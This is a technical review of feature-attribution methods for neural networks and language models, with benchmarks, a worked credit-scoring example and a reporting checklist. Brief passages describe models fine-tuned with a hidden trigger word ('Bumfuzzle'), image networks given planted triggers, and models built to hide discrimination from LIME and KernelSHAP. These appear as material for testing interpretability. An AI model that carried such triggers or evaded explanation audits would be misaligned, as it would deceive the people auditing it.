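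### Shapes on textured backgrounds

The image tests in *XAI-Units* provide evidence that attributions can reflect what a network has learned. The images show geometric shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. Every shape appears equally often on every background in the balanced dataset, but in the imbalanced one some shapes appear more often on particular backgrounds, so a network can use the background as a shortcut. The score is the share of absolute attribution that falls on the object and a thin border around it.

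| Method | Convolutional network, balanced | Convolutional network, imbalanced | Vision transformer, balanced | Vision transformer, imbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.944 | 0.522 | 0.708 | 0.575 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.955 | 0.497 | 0.708 | 0.575 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.949 | 0.531 | 0.675 | 0.491 |
| Network's accuracy | 0.862 | 0.925 | 0.818 | 0.958 |

For the convolutional network, about 95 per cent of the attribution fell on the object after balanced training and about half after imbalanced training. The backgrounds are textured, so a black baseline does not remove them from the map as it did in SMERF. The drop in attribution to the object is hard to reconcile with the idea that these attributions are nearly independent of the network. The standard deviation over five random starts was above 0.2 after imbalanced training, which suggests that some networks relied on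 the background much more than others.

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses attention, a set of learned weights, to combine information from any of them. On balanced data, only about 70 per cent of its attribution fell on the object. The paper suggests that a transformer, unlike a convolutional network, has no built-in bias towards nearby pixels, so it can use the background more freely. If so, the lower score accurately reflects the transformer's behaviour.

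It could also come from the methods. A background that hardly affects the output can still have steep slopes that cancel out, and taking absolute values would count those slopes in full. The agreement between the three methods doesn't rule this out, because all of them depend on gradients or a close substitute. DeepLIFT and Input×Gradient even give identical results on the transformer, which suggests that the software used ordinary gradients for both.

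A direct test would keep the object, replace the background and measure how much the output changes. If the transformer's output changed much more than the convolutional network's, the difference would come from what the networks use. The accuracies are not enough to tell, because 0.862 and 0.818 are close and each has a standard deviation of 0.12.

### A trigger word in a language model

For text, *XAI-Units* uses two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, both fine-tuned to answer with one Chinese character whenever the prompt contains the rare word "Bumfuzzle". A correct attribution for that answer should give all the credit to this trigger word. Both versions always respond to the trigger, but the second was fine-tuned more aggressively, which cut its accuracy on school mathematics problems from about 50 per cent to 8 per cent.

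The score divides the attribution on the trigger word by the positive attributions. The paper describes the denominator as covering only the other words, but perfect scores of 1 make sense only if it includes the trigger too.

| Method | Aggressively tuned model | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 1.000 | 0.078 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.669 | 0.057 |
| LIME | 0.367 | 0.018 |
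| KernelSHAP | 0.135 | 0.013 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.040 | −0.006 |

The order is the same for both models, but with ordinary fine-tuning it means little, because most of the standard deviations are larger than the scores. The paper does not explain why those scores are so low. The model may split the unusual word into several tokens and still recognise it when one is missing, so removing tokens one at a time would have little effect.

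Feature ablation suits a rule that depends on one word, because it measures how the answer changes when each word is removed. Only removing the trigger changes the answer. The other methods should also do well on such a rule. In the Shapley calculation, the trigger changes the output by the full amount wherever it comes in the order, so even one sampled order gives the exact Shapley values. The method scored 0.669, so the model's output must also depend on other words, at least in the half-empty prompts that the method creates.

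The paper again attributes the low scores of LIME and KernelSHAP to nonlinearity, but the one-word rule is linear in the masks, so both methods would recover it with enough masks and no penalty. The scores are more likely low because the model departs from the rule on half-empty prompts and because, as in the tabular tests, there were too few masks for the number of features.

Integrated Gradients has a different problem with text. A language model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, and the straight line from a blank token's embedding to a real token's embedding passes through points that don't correspond to any token. The gradients along this line may be a poor guide to how the model handles real prompts.

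A small change to the rule would make ablation fail. Suppose the model gives the special answer if the prompt contains "refund" *or* "invoice", and the prompt contains both.

Removing either word leaves the answer unchanged, so ablation gives both a score of zero, as it did with the two smoke detectors. Removing words in pairs would reveal the cause, but a 200-word prompt has 19,900 pairs to test. The perfect score of 1.000 is therefore good evidence about rules that depend on a single word, but no evidence about rules that any one of several words can trigger.

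### Which output to explain

Ordinary generated text has many outputs to explain, while a trigger test has one obvious output. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that scores for ordinary generated text have no fixed meaning until the analyst has made five choices. His example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The table applies the choices to the question of which English words led to "noir".

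| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| the score to attribute | the log-probability of "noir" |
| what stays fixed | the generated words "Le chien est" |
| the output to explain | the word "noir" |
| how the model generates text | one token at a time, from left to right |
| the features that can receive credit | the words of the English prompt |

If the generated words can also receive credit, "Le chien est" may get most of it, because a French sentence that begins this way often continues with an adjective. That answers a reasonable question about how the model predicts its next word, but concluding that the English prompt hardly mattered would be a mistake, which Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. Someone investigating a false statement in a summary could make the same mistake by blaming the model's earlier words instead of a misleading passage in the source document.

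One experiment applied Integrated Gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, a language model, using 120 factual questions and answers of up to 16 tokens. When all tokens could receive credit, the model's own words got 29 per cent of the absolute attribution, the question 25 per cent and the system prompt 10 per cent. The remaining 36 per cent went to formatting tokens, much of it to the marker that opens the sequence, which carries no content.

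Holding the generated words fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.63, and only about half of the top five tokens were the same. With the generated words fixed, the scores cover only the prompt's direct effect on the next word and omit its indirect effect through the words the model had already generated. To explain a whole answer, an analyst can attribute the summed log-probabilities of all its tokens to the prompt, while keeping the original answer in place.

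The choice of score matters even for a single token. The rank correlation was 0.57 between attributions of the token's raw score and its log-probability, and 0.47 between its log-probability and its probability. The first difference arises because a word that raises the scores of all possible tokens equally changes the raw score but not the probability. The second is less obvious, because probability and log-probability always rise and fall together. Their slopes are related by

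$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p\,\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial x_i}.$$

The gradient of a token's probability $p$ is $p$ times the gradient of its log-probability. At a single input, $p$ is the same for every feature, so the plain gradient ranks the features identically for both quantities. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a line on which $p$ changes. Attributing the probability instead of the log-probability therefore gives more weight to points where the token is likely, which can change the ranking.

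### Jumps between experts

Integrated Gradients should be complete, but the proof requires the output to change without jumps along the line from the baseline to the input. OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, does not meet this condition. Its router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts, and a slight change in the input can make the router pick a different expert, which makes the output jump.

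A function that equals $x$ below ½ and $x + 1$ from ½ upwards rises by 2 between 0 and 1. Integrated Gradients gives a score of only 1, because the slope is 1 on both sides of the jump. Using more steps doesn't recover the missing 1, because the jump has no slope to measure.

Nguyen measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output, as a percentage of that change. On 60 questions, the median gap was 56 per cent with 20 steps, 121 per cent with 50 and 47 per cent with 200. He then fixed the router's selection to the experts used for the actual input. With the experts fixed, the gap fell from 37 per cent at 50 steps to 17 per cent at 200. At 200 steps, it was smaller than without fixed experts on 57 of the 60 questions.

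Fixing the experts also changes the function being explained. In the example above, the function becomes $x + 1$ everywhere, so the output rises only from 1 to 2 and the score of 1 is complete. But the baseline's output now includes the effect of switching experts, so the scores no longer account for it.

The rankings could still be useful when the gap was large, at least by the low standard of beating a random order. When Nguyen removed tokens in order of their scores, this order did better than random orders for 91 per cent of the generated tokens. When he restored tokens instead, it did better for 78 per cent. The size of the gap was only weakly related to these results.

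He adds that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to Integrated Gradients on this model, because the theorem covers only complete methods and the scores here miss part of the output's change. He is correct, but missing part of that change does not make the scores a better guide to what a small change in the prompt would do.

### Relevance propagation in transformers

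Methods that pass relevance backwards face a related difficulty because attention multiplies activations. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) examined AttnLRP in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*. AttnLRP is a version of LRP for transformers that splits the relevance of a product equally among its factors. They applied this rule to $x_1x_2x_3$ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24.

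| How the network multiplies | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The two networks compute the same function, yet $x_1$ and $x_3$ swap scores. In both networks, Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values from a baseline of zero give each feature 8, and ablation gives each 24. The researchers found the same dependence on the order of multiplication in two small image networks that differed only in that order. AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of 0.79 instead of 1.

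Standard transformers apply a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this regrouping. When all the attention scores are large and similar, the softmax produces nearly equal attention weights, and AttnLRP's local approximation can miss how much removing one word would change the output. CP-LRP, an older variant, avoids this approximation by treating the attention weights as constants.

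You et al. compared both variants with ablation on BERT, an older language model, trained to classify film reviews. The SST dataset contains short texts, and the IMDB dataset contains longer ones. The removal score compares the effects of removing the least relevant words first and removing the most relevant words first. A higher score is better.

| Method | Correlation with ablation: SST | IMDB | Removal score: SST | IMDB |
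|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

CP-LRP agrees with ablation much better on the short texts but not on the long ones. The researchers use this agreement as their main measure of quality, but it may be a poor measure on the long reviews, where ablation has worse removal scores than both variants of LRP. A long review often expresses the same opinion several times, so removing one word changes little and ablation underrates every word that expresses it, as in the rule with "refund" and "invoice". The results support using CP-LRP on short texts as a substitute for ablation that takes less compute, but they don't show that it is more faithful in general.

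### Failures on real tasks

Most of these tests use short prompts or planted rules. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied AttnLRP to mistakes that small language models made on standard benchmarks for following instructions, mathematics, coding and long tasks with tools. To explain why a model preferred a wrong token to a better one, they attributed the difference between the two tokens' scores. Anything that raises both scores equally cancels out, which removes the problem with raw scores described above.

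The question makes sense only if someone can identify the token where the answer went wrong. The researchers used four language models to propose the earliest such token, and people checked the proposals. They then looked for an alternative token that would put the model back on a correct path. They required the wrong token's score to exceed the alternative's by more than 1, which means the model gives the wrong token at least 2.7 times the alternative's probability.

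| Benchmark | Failures collected | Share that met the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 265 | 20.8% |
| Long tasks with tools (GAIA2) | 300 | 17.0% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 91 | 40.7% |
| Coding (EvalPlus) | 270 | 19.6% |

Only about a fifth of the 926 failures qualified. Many mistakes have no single wrong token, or no single replacement that would repair the answer. The conditions were deliberately strict, so the method may apply to more failures, but with less certainty about what the scores explain.

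Tan and colleagues report that, in the qualifying cases, the attributions were informative for some failures but not all. They chose AttnLRP because it had been the most faithful method for transformers in earlier tests and because it scales to long inputs. The tool-use prompts averaged 12,374 tokens, so ablating one token at a time would take more than 12,000 runs for a single mistake. A developer can use the attribution map to choose a few passages, edit them, and run the model again to see whether the mistake disappears.

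## Choosing a method for a given model

### How data scientists choose now

Many data scientists run several attribution methods on the same prediction but have no agreed way to choose when the results conflict. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists recruited through explainability groups and mailing lists at three American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods, and 21 said they often saw them disagree. The interviewees judged disagreement mainly by which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. All but one thought comparing raw values across methods made no sense.

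Krishna and colleagues applied six methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP) to models for tables, news text and photographs. One model was a neural network that uses seven features to predict whether a defendant is classed as high risk for reoffending. On this network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants. Estimation error explains little of this disagreement, because the researchers increased the number of samples until the scores settled and ran KernelSHAP on all 128 feature masks.

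Much of the disagreement came from comparing different quantities. The gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and Input×Gradient with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs consistently disagreed with each other. The methods also disagreed on logistic regression, which is a linear model followed by an S-shaped curve.

Some of the agreement figures need to be compared with chance. Krishna and colleagues treat agreement below 75 per cent as a real disagreement. Two random rankings of seven features share 71 per cent of their top five on average, but have the same feature in a given position only 14 per cent of the time. The 75 per cent threshold is therefore barely above chance for top-five overlap but far above it for matching positions.

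A second study asked 25 people, 12 of whom had also given interviews, to compare pairs of explanations chosen because they disagreed. Participants favoured KernelSHAP in 66.7 per cent of disagreements and Input×Gradient in 7.0 per cent. The most common reasons were a method's theory or publication date (33 per cent), a match with intuition (32 per cent) and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23 per cent). Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules, five had no clear way to decide, and two suggested measuring fidelity. The paper's finding that 86 per cent use ad hoc rules or don't know what to do is therefore based on 12 of these 14 people.

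Intuition is a particularly poor guide for debugging, which aims to find behaviour that nobody expected. *AGOP-IxG* also warns against choosing an attribution method by reputation, and suggests that automated modelling software should let users see and change the method.

### Stating the question

The choice of method starts with what the user wants to know:

- **The effect of a small change.** This calls for sensitivity, measured over changes of the size that matters to the user.
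- **The share of a score.** This calls for contributions from a stated baseline.
- **The features a model uses overall.** This calls for a summary over many inputs, and the user must choose between importance for the output and for accuracy.
- **The features that are informative about the target.** This calls for a measure of association that uses the data as well as the model.

One of Krishna and colleagues' interviewees described two explanations, one in which bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal and one in which it counted against it. Both could be correct. If a linear model raises the risk of refusal with each bankruptcy, the slope is positive for every applicant. But if the baseline is the average applicant, who has a few bankruptcies, the contribution of bankruptcy is negative for an applicant with none.

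Gradients are useless for decision trees, whose outputs are flat between jumps. TreeSHAP instead follows the branches to compute exact Shapley values for a collection of trees. The number of steps it takes is proportional to $TLD^2$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the number of leaves per tree and $D$ their depth. With 100 trees, 32 leaves and a depth of 5, that is 80,000 basic steps, however many features the data have. Sarpong and Commey recommend interventional TreeSHAP as the default for tabular data.

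### Measuring nonlinearity near the input

Three inexpensive checks show whether the distinction between methods will matter for a given prediction.

The analyst can start by checking how the gradients change along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Integrated Gradients already computes them, so they only need to be saved before averaging. If each feature's gradient stays nearly constant, multiplying it by the feature's distance from its baseline value gives the contribution, and gradient and contribution methods describe the same linear behaviour. A changing gradient may reflect the feature's own nonlinear effect or an interaction with other features, because all the features change together along the line.

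The analyst should next check how well a linear surrogate fits, using $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogate reproduces. It should be computed on altered copies that weren't used to fit the surrogate. Han and colleagues point out that LIME software generally doesn't set aside separate copies for this, so a surrogate can overfit a small number of copies. A low $R^2$ is a good reason to distrust the surrogate's scores, but a high one shows a good fit only on the kind of copies used, and the surrogate may still miss an interaction.

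The analyst can find interactions by measuring joint effects directly. For 20 features, testing every pair takes 211 model runs: one with every feature at the baseline, 20 with one feature at its actual value, and 190 with two features at their actual values. A joint effect near zero rules out an interaction only between the values tested, so repeating the test from another baseline is worthwhile.

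### Testing the candidates

Once these checks suggest a behaviour, the analyst can build a small model with that behaviour and see which methods recover the known answer. The generated data should have realistic ranges and correlations, and the network should be the same type as the real one. Sarpong and Commey describe a version for text in which Bastings and colleagues plant a shortcut word in the training data, verify that the trained model uses it, and check whether the method ranks the word near the top.

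The remaining candidates then go to the real model, where the analyst varies three settings:

- **The baseline.** Scores that change sign between reasonable baselines need an explanation of what each baseline represents.
- **The sample budget.** The analyst increases it until the scores settle. For their tabular models, Krishna and colleagues used 3,000 altered copies for LIME and 1,500 steps for Integrated Gradients, far more than many default settings.
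- **The random seed.** Repeating the method with new random draws shows its estimation error. Retraining the model with a new seed shows whether the scores depend on one training run.

The type of model can matter more than the seed. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports 93,510 comparisons between the attributions of accurate tree, linear and neural models. Attributions differed more between models of different types than between models of the same type, by 0.92 standard deviations. In a stricter experiment, attributions within a type had a correlation of 1.000, but that experiment deliberately removed random variation in training, so it doesn't show that attributions are stable across seeds. A bank that replaces a linear model with an equally accurate tree model may therefore start giving customers different reasons for the same decisions.

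Finally, the analyst tests the attributions by changing the highest-ranked features and running the model again. The features should be changed by a small step if the question is about sensitivity, or returned to their baseline values if it is about contributions. The analyst can compare the result with the effect of changing the same number of randomly chosen features. If a feature rarely changes alone in reality, the test should also change it together with the features that normally change with it.

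### Methods for each question

The last column of the table gives the evidence for each recommendation. "Theorem" means the recommendation follows mathematically from the stated conditions, "repeated" means several studies support it, and "single" means it rests on one study of each method. Here $d$ is the number of features.

| Question | Model behaviour | Suitable methods | Known failures | Cost | Evidence |
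|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change | smooth near the input | gradient | says nothing about large changes | one backward pass | theorem |
| Small change | erratic slopes | SmoothGrad or C-LIME, with noise as large as the change | the noise width can decide which features matter | tens to thousands of runs | theorem |
| Share of a score | linear or additive | Integrated Gradients, Shapley values, occlusion | another baseline can reverse the signs | $d + 1$ runs for occlusion | theorem |
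| Share of a score | saturation | Integrated Gradients, Shapley values | the gradient misses the feature; occlusion misses features that can replace each other | usually 20 to 300 gradients | theorem |
| Share of a score | interactions | well-sampled Shapley values, with pair scores | KernelSHAP and LIME are unreliable with few masks | $2^d$ runs, or hundreds to thousands if sampled | repeated |
| Share of a score | decision trees | TreeSHAP | versions differ on correlated features | $TLD^2$ steps | theorem |
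| Use overall, by output | additive | size of the gradient across rows | no test with correlated features or interactions | one backward pass per row | single |
| Use overall, by accuracy | correlated features or interactions | SAGE | can credit unused features; needs many examples | many runs over the data | single |
| Use overall, by region | different rules in different regions | GRANITE, R-LOCO | R-LOCO fails on products; GRANITE gives the splitting feature a low score | repeated splitting or retraining | single |
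| Informative about the target | linear, with suppressors | activation pattern | credits unused features; misses purely joint information | one pass over the data | theorem |
| Informative about the target | nonlinear, with suppressors | PatternLocal | needs tuning; mixed results on brain scans | a surrogate and nearby examples | single |
| Cause of a text answer | one decisive word | ablation | misses words that can replace each other | one run per word | single |

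### A credit model in which age changes the effect of income

A lender's neural network gives a 25-year-old applicant a score of 550, below the 580 needed for a loan. The applicant earns 80,000 dollars and owes 15,000. Suppose the network behaves as follows, with income and debt in thousands of dollars, although the analyst doesn't know the formula:

$$f = 500 + \bigl(1 + 0.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{age} - 40)\bigr) \times \text{income} - 2 \times \text{debt}$$

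Each thousand dollars of income is worth one point up to age 40, and a tenth of a point more for each year over 40.

The applicant asks why their score is lower than the scores of people who get loans, so the baseline should be a typical approved applicant, who is 50, earns 60,000, owes 10,000 and scores 600. The analyst then has to explain each feature's share of the −50 difference.

The slopes along the line from the approved applicant to this one are far from constant.

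| Position on the line | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope for income | 2 | 1.375 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slope for age | 6 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope for debt | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The pair test shows that the cause is an interaction between income and age. Giving the approved applicant only the higher income adds 40 points, and giving them only the lower age removes 60. These effects sum to −20, but making both changes removes 40 points, so the joint effect is −20. Neither feature has a joint effect with debt.

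A linear surrogate would not have shown this. One fitted to all eight combinations of the two people's features, weighted equally, has an $R^2$ of 0.98. Another, fitted to copies with slightly different ages, incomes and debts, has an $R^2$ of 1 but gives age a score of zero, because income has the same effect at age 24 as at 26.

The candidate methods give these scores:

| Scores | Income | Age | Debt | Sum |
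|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | −2 | – |
| Integrated Gradients, approved applicant as baseline | 24 | −64 | −10 | −50 |
| Exact Shapley values, approved applicant as baseline | 30 | −70 | −10 | −50 |
| Occlusion, approved applicant as baseline | 20 | −80 | −10 | −70 |
| Exact Shapley values, average applicant as baseline | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The average applicant is 40, earns 50,000 and owes 15,000. Age has no effect from that baseline, because nobody gets extra points for income until after 40. The pair test would also have found nothing. The average applicant scores only 520 and would not get a loan either, so this baseline doesn't fit the question.

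Sarpong and Commey propose three checks before calling a disagreement between methods real: the methods should explain the same output and use the same features, their baselines and treatment of absent features should match, and neither should have a large approximation error. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley values pass all three here. They differ only in how they divide the joint effect of income and age, so the clearest answer reports that effect separately: +40 for income, −60 for age, −20 for the two together and −10 for debt. The applicant's higher income would have added 40 points at age 50 but adds only 20 at age 25.

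With three features, exact Shapley values take eight model runs. If the analyst sampled feature orders instead, income would get 40 points in half of them and 20 in the other half, so its estimated attribution would have a standard error of 2 points after 25 orders. The mixed inputs are also realistic, because there are 25-year-olds who earn 60,000 and 50-year-olds who earn 80,000.

Changing the inputs confirms the result. Setting the age to 50 raises the score by 80, as the occlusion score implies. Setting both age and income to the approved applicant's values raises it by 40, as their Shapley values imply, since −70 and +30 add up to −40.

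What the applicant could do about the refusal depends on how sensitive the score is to each input. The gradient suggests that the score would rise by one point for each extra $1,000 of income and by two for each $1,000 of debt repaid. Running the model shows that either an extra $30,000 of income or full repayment of the debt would bring the score to 580. Age is the main reason for the gap, but the applicant can't change it.

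An auditor who wants to know how the model treats all applicants should report income's effect separately for different ages. If half the applicants were 30 and the other half 50, the partial dependence plot for income would have a slope of 1.5, which is incorrect for both groups. None of these scores shows whether young people with high incomes are less likely to repay, which can only be learned from repayment records.

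### What to record

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. The checklist is not an agreed standard. The table applies it to the applicant's Shapley values.

| Item | Record for the credit case |
|---|---|
| R1. Model and output | the lender's network; credit score of one applicant |
| R2. Features and display | income, age and debt; signed scores in points |
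| R3. Baseline | a typical approved applicant: 50 years old, income 60,000, debt 10,000 |
| R4. Meaning of absence | an absent feature takes its baseline value |
| R5. Path or sampling | all eight combinations of features |
| R6. Mathematical properties | scores add up to −50; joint effects divide equally |
| R7. Approximation and randomness | exact, so no seed or sampling error |
| R8. Sanity check | how far the scores change when the network's weights are random |
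| R9. Faithfulness and stability | resetting income, age or debt changes the score by −20, +80 or +10; the attributions are the same at age 26 |
| R10. Known failures | single scores hide the joint effect of −20; the average applicant as baseline hides the effect of age |

The sanity check in R8 comes from Adebayo and colleagues. If an attribution map looks much the same after the network's weights are randomized, it can't be explaining what the network learned. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution failed this test. Passing the test is necessary, but it doesn't show that the scores are right.

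Sarpong and Commey illustrate their checklist with TreeSHAP on a credit-risk model, but the completed checklist still has gaps. It reports no sampling error, although the baseline is 1,000 reference rows and another 1,000 would give slightly different scores. For R9 it reports an infidelity of 0.012 but no measure of stability, which the checklist also requires. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output predicted from the scores and the actual change. The figure means little without a comparison, because scores of zero for every feature would also give a low infidelity if the output hardly changes. The infidelity test also uses small random changes to the input, which test sensitivity, whereas TreeSHAP measures contributions.

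The checklist would be more useful if it included the user's question in plain words, since none of its ten items covers what the scores are for. It would also help to include whether the scores remain similar in a retrained model or in an equally accurate model of another type.

### Why agreement between methods is weak evidence

In the credit case, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and exact Shapley values all give age a score of zero when the average applicant is the baseline. Despite this agreement, anyone who used these results to explain why the applicant scored below approved applicants would miss the main reason, which is age.

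Methods also agree when they share a procedure. Krishna and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP on photographs divided into segments. Both methods hide segments, so if this produces unnatural images that distort the network's output, it affects both sets of attributions. Similarly, most of the methods that Clark and colleagues tested gave more attribution to bright areas, so agreement on a bright watermark is weak evidence that the network relies on it.

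Developers can also make attribution methods agree deliberately. Slack and colleagues showed how to build a model that discriminates against real people but behaves harmlessly on the artificial rows that LIME and KernelSHAP create, so both methods can give explanations that don't reveal the discrimination. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), for a more benign purpose, adds agreement between explanations to the training objective so that developers can control how much the explanations disagree. High agreement in such a network partly reflects that objective, so it is weaker evidence that the scores are correct.

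Agreement between attribution methods is more informative when they estimate the same quantity but have different sources of error. If sampled Shapley values and Integrated Gradients match on a model that is close to additive, a large estimation error in either is unlikely. Changing the features and observing the output is a better test because it doesn't rely on a second attribution method.

### Whether attribution helps in practice

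Critics object that attribution has seldom helped anyone with a practical task, such as finding a fault in a model. Studies by Hase and Bansal, by Adebayo and colleagues and by Denain and Steinhardt tested whether explanations help predict how a network will respond to certain inputs. Some methods usually failed, and others succeeded only occasionally. Attribution also explains only inputs that someone already has, so it can't by itself reveal a failure on inputs that nobody has tried. A developer might learn as much by looking for what failed test examples have in common.

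Casper and colleagues (2023) directly tested how well attribution methods find faults in a model. They gave an image network hidden triggers, small patterns that make it produce a chosen wrong answer, and explained the triggered images with 16 methods from Captum. Most methods usually came closer to the true location of the trigger than an edge detector did, but only one consistently came closer than a blank map.

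The result is discouraging, though the distance measure exaggerates the failure. Suppose a trigger covers 2 per cent of the image, and a map gives it a score of 1 and everything else 0.05. A person would spot the trigger at once, yet the map's average distance from the correct answer is 0.049, which is worse than a blank map's 0.02. Still, beating a blank map is not a demanding standard, since a map that marked only a single pixel of the trigger would do so.

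Ziegler and colleagues (2022) showed people which words most influenced a language classifier, which helped them edit texts into new ones that the classifier got wrong. The method revealed unknown faults, but it took a lot of human work and searched only near existing examples. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez used attribution in training instead. They penalised large gradients on features that people had marked as irrelevant, which produced accurate models that relied less on false cues. This works only for cues that someone has already identified.

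These results support using attribution to suggest what to test, especially when a model has thousands of features, too many to test individually. A direct experiment is better when the question is about a specific change to a few features and the altered inputs are realistic. For example, an auditor who suspects age discrimination can change the age in real applications, along with anything that would normally change with it, and compare the scores. This test is also harder to evade than LIME or KernelSHAP if the altered applications look real.

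A simpler model is the better choice when it predicts about as well as a more complex one. In Krishna and colleagues' experiments, logistic regression and the neural network both reached 84 per cent accuracy on the defendant data. On German credit data, logistic regression reached 74 per cent and the network 70 per cent, or about 8 fewer correct predictions in a test set of 200 applicants. The lender in the credit case could fit a linear model with one extra term that lets the weight of income depend on age. The lender could then read the effect of income at every age from the formula.
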